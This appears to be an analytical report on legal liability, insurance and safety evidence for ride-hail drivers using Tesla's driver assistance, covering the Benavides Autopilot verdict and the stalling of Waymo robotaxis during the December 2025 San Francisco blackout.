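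Lyft has tightened its rules only for cars without drivers. In June 2026, its chief executive announced that driverless vehicles on the platform must combine different types of sensor, because glare or fog could disable every camera at once. Risher (2026), in *We're setting a multi-sensor safety standard for autonomous rides*, added that the policy "does not affect" drivers who use driver assistance in their own cars. A Tesla that relies on cameras alone therefore cannot carry Lyft passengers without a driver, but it can carry them under FSD if a driver is supervising. Lyft is in effect relying on the driver to see what the cameras miss, which is reasonable if the driver is watching, but Lyft has no obvious way to check.

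Officials in California, Nevada and Arizona told Reuters that they did not regulate the practice, because their rules for automated vehicles do not cover driver assistance. Federal regulators have focused on the software. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. A defect investigation can lead to a recall, but it would not limit how long a ride-hail driver may supervise the system.

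Tesla has given conflicting messages about supervision. Its *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, written for its own ride service, warn passengers that the car is not autonomous and needs "active driver supervision". But in December 2025 Elon Musk said that a new version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the traffic. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state, and ride-hail drivers already keep a phone in view to receive job offers. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the United States.

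### Insurance depends on what the app was doing

On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco hit and killed Sofia Liu, a six-year-old on a pedestrian crossing. He was logged in to the app but not on a trip, so Uber at first denied responsibility. It later settled with the family. California then passed a law requiring insurance for the time drivers spend waiting for a ride request, and most other states adopted similar rules.

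American insurers now divide a driver's day into phases. The amounts below are typical, but they vary by state.

| Phase | Cover for people the driver injures |
|---|---|
| App off | The driver's personal policy |
| Logged in, waiting for a request | $50,000 per person and $100,000 per crash, often only if the personal insurer refuses to pay |
| On the way to a pick-up | $1 million per crash |
| Passenger on board | $1 million per crash |

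Personal car insurance usually excludes paid driving, so it may not cover a driver who is logged in. The platform's policy covers damage to the driver's own car only if the driver has also bought collision cover, and Uber's standard deductible is $2,500.

None of this depends on whether FSD was on, because the policy insures the driver's liability and the law treats the person supervising a Level 2 system as the driver. This helps an injured passenger, who can make a claim without proving anything about the software.

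Crashes like Yoon's can also leave passengers with too little insurance cover. When another motorist is at fault, the passenger claims first against that motorist's insurance, which may be small or non-existent. Platforms often carry extra cover for this, but in January 2026 California cut the required amount from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash.

### A left turn that goes wrong

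Suppose Dana drives for Uber in her own Tesla and is taking Lewis to the airport. She has FSD on and one hand on the wheel. The car begins a left turn across the path of an oncoming pickup truck. Dana brakes half a second too late, and Lewis suffers injuries that a jury later values at $1.5 million. The pickup driver did nothing wrong, and nobody else is hurt.

A real crash in Batavia, Illinois, in March 2026 had similar features, although nobody has reported that it was a ride-hail trip. A Tesla turning left at 24 mph hit a pickup, killing Maggie Espinosa, the Tesla's front-seat passenger. Tesla told regulators it had verified that driver assistance was engaged. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, inferred that the system was FSD because Tesla's simpler Autopilot does not make such turns. He added that this does not show that FSD was at fault.

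Lewis's easiest claim is against Dana. He must show that a reasonably careful driver would have prevented the turn or stopped it sooner, which is fairly simple to argue because she had a duty to supervise the car. Dana can reply that she had no time to react. But a jury may ask why she let the car attempt a turn across traffic at all, and blaming the car is a weak answer when her job was to intervene.

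The platform's insurer would defend Dana and pay up to $1 million. Most injuries cost far less than that, so the contractor defence is less harmful to passengers than it sounds. Lewis's injuries cost more than the limit, so he has a reason to pursue the companies.

Uber would reply that Dana runs her own business. Uber's published driver agreement calls the two sides "independent business enterprises" and has drivers confirm this each time they open the app. The Community Guidelines add that drivers are not Uber's agents, "actual, ostensible, or otherwise". The word "ostensible" matters because a company can be liable for someone who only appears to act for it, if a customer reasonably relies on that appearance. Lewis ordered an Uber, paid Uber and had never heard of Dana, so he has a decent argument for holding Uber liable on that basis.

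In February 2026, a federal jury in Phoenix found that an Uber driver who had sexually assaulted a passenger was the company's apparent agent, and ordered Uber to pay her $8.5 million. The jury rejected her claim that Uber itself had been negligent, and Uber said it would appeal. A crash claim might succeed on the same basis in some states, but Texas and Florida have laws that protect ride-hail companies from most claims based only on a driver's negligence.

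Lewis could also claim that Uber itself was negligent. Uber's chief executive has said publicly that drivers use FSD, and in 2024 Uber began sending trip destinations to Tesla's navigation screen, which makes FSD easier to use for work. Lewis would still need to identify something Uber should have done that would have prevented the crash. The one-hand rule wouldn't have helped, because Dana was obeying it.

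The passenger may not get a jury trial on this claim, because Uber's terms generally send disputes to private arbitration. In 2024, a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple badly hurt in an Uber crash had to arbitrate because someone had accepted the terms on their account while ordering a meal. An arbitrator can still award compensation, but the decision sets no precedent for later passengers.

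Lewis would argue that Tesla's software was defective, or that the company failed to warn drivers properly or make sure they were supervising. Tesla would blame Dana. Juries can divide fault between Tesla and a driver, as one in Miami did in 2025 when it held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Lewis's difficulty would be the cost of obtaining the car's data and hiring experts to interpret it.

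Tesla does not volunteer that data. In the Batavia case it blacked out its account of the crash, which software the car was running and whether Tesla intended the system for use on that road, calling this confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla also withheld its explanations for two fatal crashes in which its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. A court can order Tesla to hand over the material, but only after someone has paid to bring a case.

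The table shows how the $1.5 million might be split in a state where Dana and Tesla each pay only for their own share of the fault.

| Outcome | Platform's insurer | Uber | Tesla | Owed by Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana wholly at fault, Uber not liable for her | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Dana wholly at fault, Uber liable for her | $1 million | $500,000 | $0 | $0, unless Uber seeks it from her |
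| Dana 60%, Tesla 40% | $900,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Tesla wholly at fault | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million | $0 |

Few drivers could pay $500,000, so in the first outcome Lewis would probably never receive it. He and Dana therefore both gain if Tesla bears part of the fault, even though he is suing her. Her insurer gains too, and it has the money to hire experts.

Uber also put forward a California ballot initiative to limit what crash victims could recover and what their lawyers could earn. Consumer Watchdog's *Uber License to Kill* (2026), a campaign document against the measure, argued that it would also apply to suits over defective vehicles, including those over automated driving software. If that reading is right, the measure would have made it harder to sue carmakers.

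### What the driver can lose

Liability insurance would protect Dana from most of Lewis's claim, but not from the other consequences of the crash. Suppose her Tesla was worth $35,000 and she owed $38,000 on it. If she had bought collision cover, the insurer would pay $32,500 after the deductible, leaving her with no car and a debt of $5,500. Without collision cover, she would owe the full $38,000.

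She may also lose access to the app. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025) lists a crash during a trip among the grounds for deactivation, along with repeated reports of unsafe driving and pending serious criminal charges. Colorado drivers have 30 days to appeal, and Uber must normally answer within 14 days. Drivers can submit dashcam video and police reports, which would help someone like Yoon, whose police report blamed the other motorist. They would help Dana less, because a video of her car turning in front of a truck doesn't show whether she or the software was steering.

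A driver who earns $900 a week would lose $1,800 during a 14-day review. She could try to recover such losses from Tesla, but her share of the fault would reduce the claim. If she were 60 per cent responsible, she could recover 40 per cent of her losses in California and nothing in the many states that bar claims by people who are mostly to blame. Even in California, a lawsuit over software would cost far more than she could win.

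If Lewis had died, Dana might also face prosecution. Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot in 2019 when his Tesla left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023, more than a year after prosecutors charged him. A ride-hail driver in his position could lose access to the app for that whole time. Liability insurance generally does not pay for a criminal defence. Uber agreed to pay for a lawyer for Vasquez, its employee, but it has no obligation to do the same for an independent contractor.

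### The case for leaving it to drivers

Ride-hail drivers choose to use FSD. They pay for it themselves and can switch it off with a touch of the brake. Several drivers Reuters interviewed used it selectively, and Avedian, who was "not completely comfortable" with it, did not use it with passengers. These experienced drivers are making judgments about a tool they know well. A safety driver like Vasquez has much less choice, because supervising the software is the whole job.

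Fatigue is a serious danger in this work. Fortune (2018) cited NHTSA figures of 83,000 drowsy-driving crashes a year in the United States between 2005 and 2009, and 846 deaths in 2014. If FSD keeps drivers fresher, banning it could cause crashes, so drivers' reports of lower stress deserve some weight. But InsideEVs' *Tesla Ubers With Full Self-Driving Are Basically Temu-Grade Robotaxis* gives a first-hand account of supervising FSD as far more stressful than driving.

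But the drivers told Reuters that they worked longer because driving was less stressful. Suppose FSD cut crashes per mile by 10 per cent and a driver responded by driving 20 per cent more. Her expected crashes would rise by 8 per cent, because 0.9 times 1.2 is 1.08. Each of her passengers would be safer, and the city would have fewer crashes if her extra trips replaced trips by drivers without FSD, but she would be more likely to lose her car. This calculation assumes that her extra hours are as safe as the others, which is optimistic if they come at the end of a long day.

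Limits on hours would not cover all the time drivers work. In 2018, Uber introduced a cap across the United States that logged drivers out for six hours after 12 hours of driving. Dodge (2018) noted that the cap did not count time parked or hours worked for Lyft, so a driver with both apps could keep driving.

Drivers choose to use FSD, which justifies holding them responsible for how they use it, including whether they watch the road and where they switch it on. That choice is a much weaker reason to hold them responsible for a sudden error that an attentive person could not have corrected. Dana can choose when to use the software, but she can't inspect it, and Tesla can change how it behaves with an overnight update.

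### What would show whether it is safer

Barnes's 2,000 trips are too few to show much about the risk of serious crashes. Even if none of them ended in one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 670 trips, because the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3/*n* when there are no events in *n* trials. American drivers average several hundred thousand miles between police-reported crashes, so an individual's clean record cannot show whether FSD makes them safer.

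NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. Those reports do not include the miles driven with it on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Researchers would need to match Tesla's records of when FSD was engaged to the platform's records of trips and hours, including trips that ended safely. They would also need to count crashes that happened just after the driver took over, since the software may have created the danger.

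In 2024, industry experts told Reuters that neither Tesla nor the platforms could tell when someone was using FSD for ride-hail work. That problem now looks easier to solve. In October 2026, the car-rental marketplace Turo began checking directly with Tesla whether a listed car has FSD activated, according to Potter's *Turo Now Lets You Rent A Tesla With Full Self-Driving*. Turo's check does not show when a driver is using the software, but Uber and Tesla could agree to share that too. Khosrowshahi has said that Uber already has "a lot of data" on its Tesla drivers, and Uber could start by publishing some of it.

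Comparing miles with FSD on and off would make the software look safer than it is, because drivers switch it off in the places they find hardest. A fairer test would take a group of Tesla drivers without FSD, offer free subscriptions to a random half, tell their passengers, and compare all crashes in the two halves, whether or not FSD was on. If full-time drivers had one crash every eight years, detecting a 20 per cent difference would take about 630 crashes, or roughly 5,000 drivers for a year. Uber has enough Teslas on its platform to attempt this. The trial should also record each driver's hours, because drivers who work longer with FSD could have more crashes even if their crash rate per mile falls.

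## The Benavides verdict and how a jury split fault between a driver and Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

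Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Bystanders are in a much stronger position to sue because they did nothing wrong, so a jury has no reason to reduce their damages.

### What McGee did and what Autopilot did

The facts below come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to trial. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead.

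The cruise control would not go above 45 mph on this unlit two-lane road, so McGee pressed the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, the screen displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but Autosteer kept steering. He never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent of the way down, and Autopilot stays engaged up to that point. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal also disabled the emergency braking.

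McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alarm for them. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert. By then the car was 46 metres from the Tahoe, and the Highway Code's figures imply that braking to a stop from 62 mph takes about 59 metres.

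Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. A lockout was meant to last for the rest of the drive, but McGee often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from a second lockout.

### The claims that reached the jury

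Bloom let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. She dismissed a manufacturing defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car differed from its intended design. She also dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation, because Florida law requires the injured people themselves to have relied on the false statement.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. One asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The other asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs criticised three parts of the design:

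- Drivers could switch Autopilot on where Tesla's own manual told them not to use Autosteer, which it said was for "highways and limited-access roads".
- The monitoring system checked for hands on the wheel and did not use a camera to check where the driver was looking.
- The car neither braked nor sounded a warning for obstacles it had detected.

The failure-to-warn claim was weaker because McGee had never opened the manual. In Florida, a driver who has not read a warning usually cannot base a claim on its wording. Bloom allowed the claim because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the manual hard to find by putting it on the touchscreen. The car showed messages to hold the wheel and stay ready to take over, but they did not mention injury or death, and Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings.

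### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents and Angulo separately, and The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* gives the breakdown.

| Claimant | Total compensation | Tesla's 33% share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's father | $24 million | $7.92 million |
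| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

McGee's 67 per cent comes to $86.43 million, but the verdict does not require him to pay it because he had settled with the plaintiffs earlier and was not a defendant. Tesla does not have to pay his share either, because in Florida each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault. Some states let victims collect the full amount from any party at fault, and under that rule Tesla would have owed much more.

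The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla and deter others. It did not reduce this sum for McGee's fault. This brought Tesla's total from $42.57 million to $242.57 million.

### Why McGee's larger share did not free Tesla

Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash. Bloom replied that an injury can have several causes, and that a defect need not be the main one. The plaintiffs had to show that the defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in causing the injury. Once they had shown that, Tesla was liable, and the percentages of fault determined only how much it would pay.

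A driver's carelessness can still free a manufacturer from liability if it is so strange that nobody could have planned for it. Under the threshold the plaintiffs gave, the conduct must be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre", and reaching for a dropped phone does not qualify.

### Tesla's best argument

Tesla's post-trial motion (2025) focused on the last half-minute before the crash. Tesla argued that McGee, with his foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel, was controlling the speed and signalling to the car that he was in charge. He had stopped at the junction dozens of times, always braking himself, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching.

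Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Emergency braking at the time was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, not the side of one parked off the road. A more sensitive system might have braked for harmless objects and caused other crashes. According to Tesla, the software recognised the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

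This is a convincing answer to the complaint about emergency braking, but less so to the complaint about where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla pointed out that of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only the Cadillac CT6 used maps to limit it to certain roads, and that its system was designed for hands-free driving. But the CT6 also shows that the technology to set such limits existed.

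Tesla argues more broadly that any safety feature may make a few drivers more reckless while protecting many others. If manufacturers have to pay for the harm those few cause, they may delay features that save lives. That is a reasonable worry about large punitive awards, but it would be a poor reason to let a driver keep using the feature after 23 lockouts.

### The argument from foreseeable misuse

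The plaintiffs argued that well before McGee dropped his phone, Tesla knew that people misused Autopilot and had records showing that McGee was one of them. Their expert Alan Moore said Tesla should have disabled Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. At the rate McGee was locked out, he would have reached three about every 12 days. Missy Cummings, the engineer who later urged ride-hail companies to ban FSD, also testified for the plaintiffs. She said the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot on the day of the crash.

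They also argued that Tesla encouraged the misuse. In a commercial, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, but the design test concerns what an ordinary consumer would expect. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving, yet he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself, a small share but a dangerous one in a large fleet.

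This argument is weakest on causation. Both experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. Cummings knew of no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often. Still, it is plausible that McGee would have looked up sooner if he had been steering unaided. Since he had 11 seconds to see the junction, a one-third share for Tesla seems defensible, though another jury could easily have chosen a smaller one.

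### The appeal and other Tesla cases

In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. In a case like this, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because the NTSB had urged carmakers in 2017 to restrict driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for, and Tesla had not done so. But in February 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, and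 described the system as state of the art. Bloom found stronger evidence against Tesla in the Benavides case than in *Banner*.

The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla should not face a $200 million punishment when the driver was mainly responsible. Two parties can both be reckless, so the driver's larger share of fault does not settle whether Tesla should be punished, though it has more bearing on the size of the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

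The two sides had agreed to a similar limit before the trial, but they disagree about how to calculate it. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla would triple only its own share of the compensatory damages, while the plaintiffs would triple the full amount. Under the plaintiffs' reading, the limit is $387 million, so the $200 million stands.

| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
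|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

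Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Leaving aside interest and legal costs, that decision will save Tesla money only if the court removes most or all of the punitive damages, cuts the compensation heavily, or orders a new trial that goes better for Tesla.

Other Autopilot cases against Tesla have ended differently. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In September 2025, it settled a suit over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado in a 2019 Autopilot crash in California. The terms are confidential, so the settlement reveals little about how Tesla values these claims.

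More recently, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That would give Tesla a better defence than it had against the Benavides family, because McGee pressed the pedal only lightly and Autosteer stayed on. Tesla is also fighting a class action by buyers over its "self-driving" advertising, but Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* describes a dispute over who may sue together, not a verdict.

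### Criminal law has no percentages

Kevin Aziz Riad, the limousine driver who received probation for vehicular manslaughter, crashed eight months after McGee did. His Tesla was travelling at 74 mph with Autopilot on when it hit a Honda Civic in Gardena, California, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Associated Press reported from a 2022 hearing that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel and nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash.

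A criminal court could not have found Riad 67 per cent guilty. Prosecutors had to prove his own gross negligence beyond reasonable doubt, and a flaw in Autopilot would have helped him only if it cast doubt on his negligence or on whether he had caused the deaths. A judge can consider a machine's contribution when sentencing, but only the driver is convicted. Some laws protect users of more highly automated cars from prosecution, but not Level 2 drivers.

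Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. They would have had to prove that the company itself had committed a crime, which is much harder than showing that a defect was probably one cause of a crash. The victims' families sued both Riad and Tesla, so the civil courts could examine Autopilot's part in the deaths, but no criminal jury examined it because Riad pleaded no contest. Elish's moral crumple zone therefore fits the criminal process better than the civil one, though the driver was not blameless in either case.

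### What the verdict means for a driver with few assets

A paid driver who hurts someone else benefits most from sharing fault with Tesla when the damages are moderate. Suppose the driver has $1 million of ride-hail insurance and a jury assigns the driver 67 per cent of the fault. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the insurance would cover the driver's share of any loss up to about $1.49 million. In a case as large as Benavides, the driver would still owe more than $85 million after the insurance paid.

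Nobody could collect that much from a ride-hail driver, so victims have good reason to settle with the driver for the insurance money and pursue Tesla for the rest. McGee's settlement shows that a driver can leave the case this way even if the jury later assigns him most of the blame. The settlement also gives the plaintiffs a reason to defend McGee, because every percentage point of fault that Tesla could shift onto him would cost them $1.29 million in compensation.

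The verdict is much less helpful to an injured driver, since most states bar claims by people who are mostly to blame. Florida adopted this rule in 2023. Under its earlier rule, which applied to crashes in 2019, a driver in McGee's position could have claimed a third of his own losses.

A driver also cannot count on another jury splitting fault the same way. The Benavides case concerned a 2019 version of Autopilot on a road where Tesla had told people not to use it. FSD (Supervised) is meant for ordinary streets, and newer Teslas use a cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching. A claim over FSD would need its own evidence of a defect. The Benavides family sued in April 2021 and waited more than four years for a verdict. In a podcast interview attached to Tesla's motion, Cummings said the plaintiffs had needed a forensics specialist to recover deleted crash data. Tesla denies any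 cover-up and says Bloom found no bad faith.

The car's records could also hurt a paid driver. McGee's 23 lockouts helped the plaintiffs show that Tesla had tolerated misuse, but they were evidence of his carelessness too. Someone who uses driver assistance for 50 hours a week could build a similar record much faster than a commuter, and a prosecutor could use it without having to prove anything about Tesla.

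## When Waymo's remote staff were overwhelmed in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and waited for a remote worker to confirm that they could cross. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five of the taxis were crowding the junction outside his apartment. His Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

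Waymo's taxis had no driver to brake, as the Tesla drivers in the Autopilot cases could have. When the software's confidence was low, it depended on remote assistants, who could not answer fast enough that evening.

### From the first dark lights to the suspension

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides, that a car stays where it is while its request is unanswered.

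San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) and the city's police, fire and emergency departments replied to that filing in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table draws on both filings and the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit republished in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

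| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars start to meet dark traffic lights, with little trouble at first |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume |
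| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a Waymo blocking a fire crew's route along Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a blocked fire truck on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |
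| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells the mayor that "all locations are clear" |

Suspending the service stopped new bookings but did not clear the streets, because every car still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or find somewhere to park. Waymo had also let passengers finish their trips. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told a city hearing in March 2026 that this was why it had not paused the service immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Some later reports may also have been about cars that had been stuck for a while.

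### How many cars got stuck

A total of 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two each. The CPUC counts a stop of that length if the car cannot proceed without outside help. The most widely repeated figure, over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, is therefore slightly wrong. It appears in the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of the hearing, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar number.

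Not all these stops blocked a junction, because Waymo's total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The city identified 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its count is certainly too low, because it left out complaints that gave no specific location, and transit staff were too busy to log everything. The number of stops that seriously obstructed someone therefore lies between 42 and 1,593, a range far too wide for planning.

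Waymo could narrow the gap in public information about the stalled cars. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, its representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later the company disclosed the total, but not where each stop happened or how long it lasted, which a fire department would most want to know.

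In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the day, Waymo emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every long stop had happened at one of those signals, there would have been fewer than 23 stops for every 100 crossings, so most crossings evidently went well. But even when the fleet's success rate is high, a single stopped car can block a narrow street and delay an ambulance.

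Counts of the cars that people had to move differ only slightly. Waymo reported that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63. SFCTA gives "at least 63". Waymo's spokesperson told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, a total of 64. Some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. The larger disagreement is over who moved the cars. The city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved one, and it suspects there were more.

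### Why a shared pool can fail so suddenly

A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, which is the worst case for a shared pool of assistants like Waymo's.

Suppose 1,000 cars share 70 assistants and each request takes one minute. If each car sends one request an hour, the assistants have 1,000 minutes of work each hour. About 17 of them are busy at any moment, so cars hardly ever wait and the company might seem overstaffed.

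Now suppose the lights fail and each car sends eight requests an hour. That makes 8,000 requests an hour, but 70 assistants can answer only 4,200, so the queue starts growing by 3,800 requests an hour.

The queue cannot keep growing at that rate, because there are only 1,000 cars and a waiting car does not send another request. If the cars send eight requests per hour of driving, the queue levels off within about half an hour. The assistants then answer 70 requests a minute, so the average car gets an answer every 14.3 minutes (1,000 divided by 70). It drives for 7.5 of those minutes, is helped for one, and waits for the other 5.8.

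| | Ordinary hour | Blackout | Blackout, when each request takes two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour of driving | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Assistants busy | About 17 | 70 | 70 |
| Cars waiting at any moment | Almost none | About 400 | About 670 |
| Average wait | Almost none | 6 minutes | 19 minutes |

The last column matters because a junction full of pedestrians and stuck cars takes longer to assess than an empty one. Doubling the time per request more than triples the wait, and the waiting cars make the next junction harder to assess.

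The real figures would differ. Waymo's pool of about 70 assistants serves its whole national fleet, and the company says it can bring in more people when demand rises. It has not published how long requests take or how many assistants were working that evening. Still, the example shows that reducing requests can help as much as hiring. If the software needed confirmation half as often, 1,000 cars would send at most 4,000 requests an hour, and the same 70 people could just about keep up.

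The order in which assistants answer requests also affects delays. In his essay on the traffic jams, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who takes requests in the order they arrive may spend a minute on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. Smith suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, which can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. He also considered whether the outage had cut the cars' wireless connection or the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that requests were backlogged.

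### Whether a car that waits in traffic is Level 4

Before the blackout, Smith wrote that he did not know what a Waymo car does while it waits for remote help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would call it Level 4. If it "would simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

Waymo confirmed in its filing that cars wait until an assistant responds, which partly answers his question. Level 4 requires a car to reach safety by itself, and a car that cannot leave a junction until somebody answers has not done that in any ordinary sense.

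Waymo has a reasonable defence under the current wording, because stopping in the car's path can count as a minimal risk condition. But nobody was standing by to drive these cars, so if Smith is right, Waymo was running a Level 3 system without the human fallback that Level 3 requires. That would be a serious problem in California, whose rules for testing without a driver have required Level 4 or 5.

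The problem with Smith's test is that it depends on how long the car pauses, and human drivers hesitate at dark junctions too. Riva, a passenger and AI engineer, told Transport Topics (2025) that he believed his Waymo "just didn't know what to do" because so many people were crossing the street. The software might behave identically during a normal five-second pause there and an abnormal five-minute one, the only difference being how quickly the remote worker answered. SAE's levels describe how a system is designed, so a car should not drop from Level 4 to Level 3 because the remote office is short of staff.

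A time limit would be a better test. If an assistant has not answered after, say, 30 seconds, the car should be able to cross cautiously when the way is clear or move out of the lane. Human advice is more than a convenience for a car that waits indefinitely, because that car needs a human to complete the fallback. Waymo's filing describes no such limit.

### Koopman's diagnosis and Waymo's changes

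Philip Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune that the stoppage was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He thought the company should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

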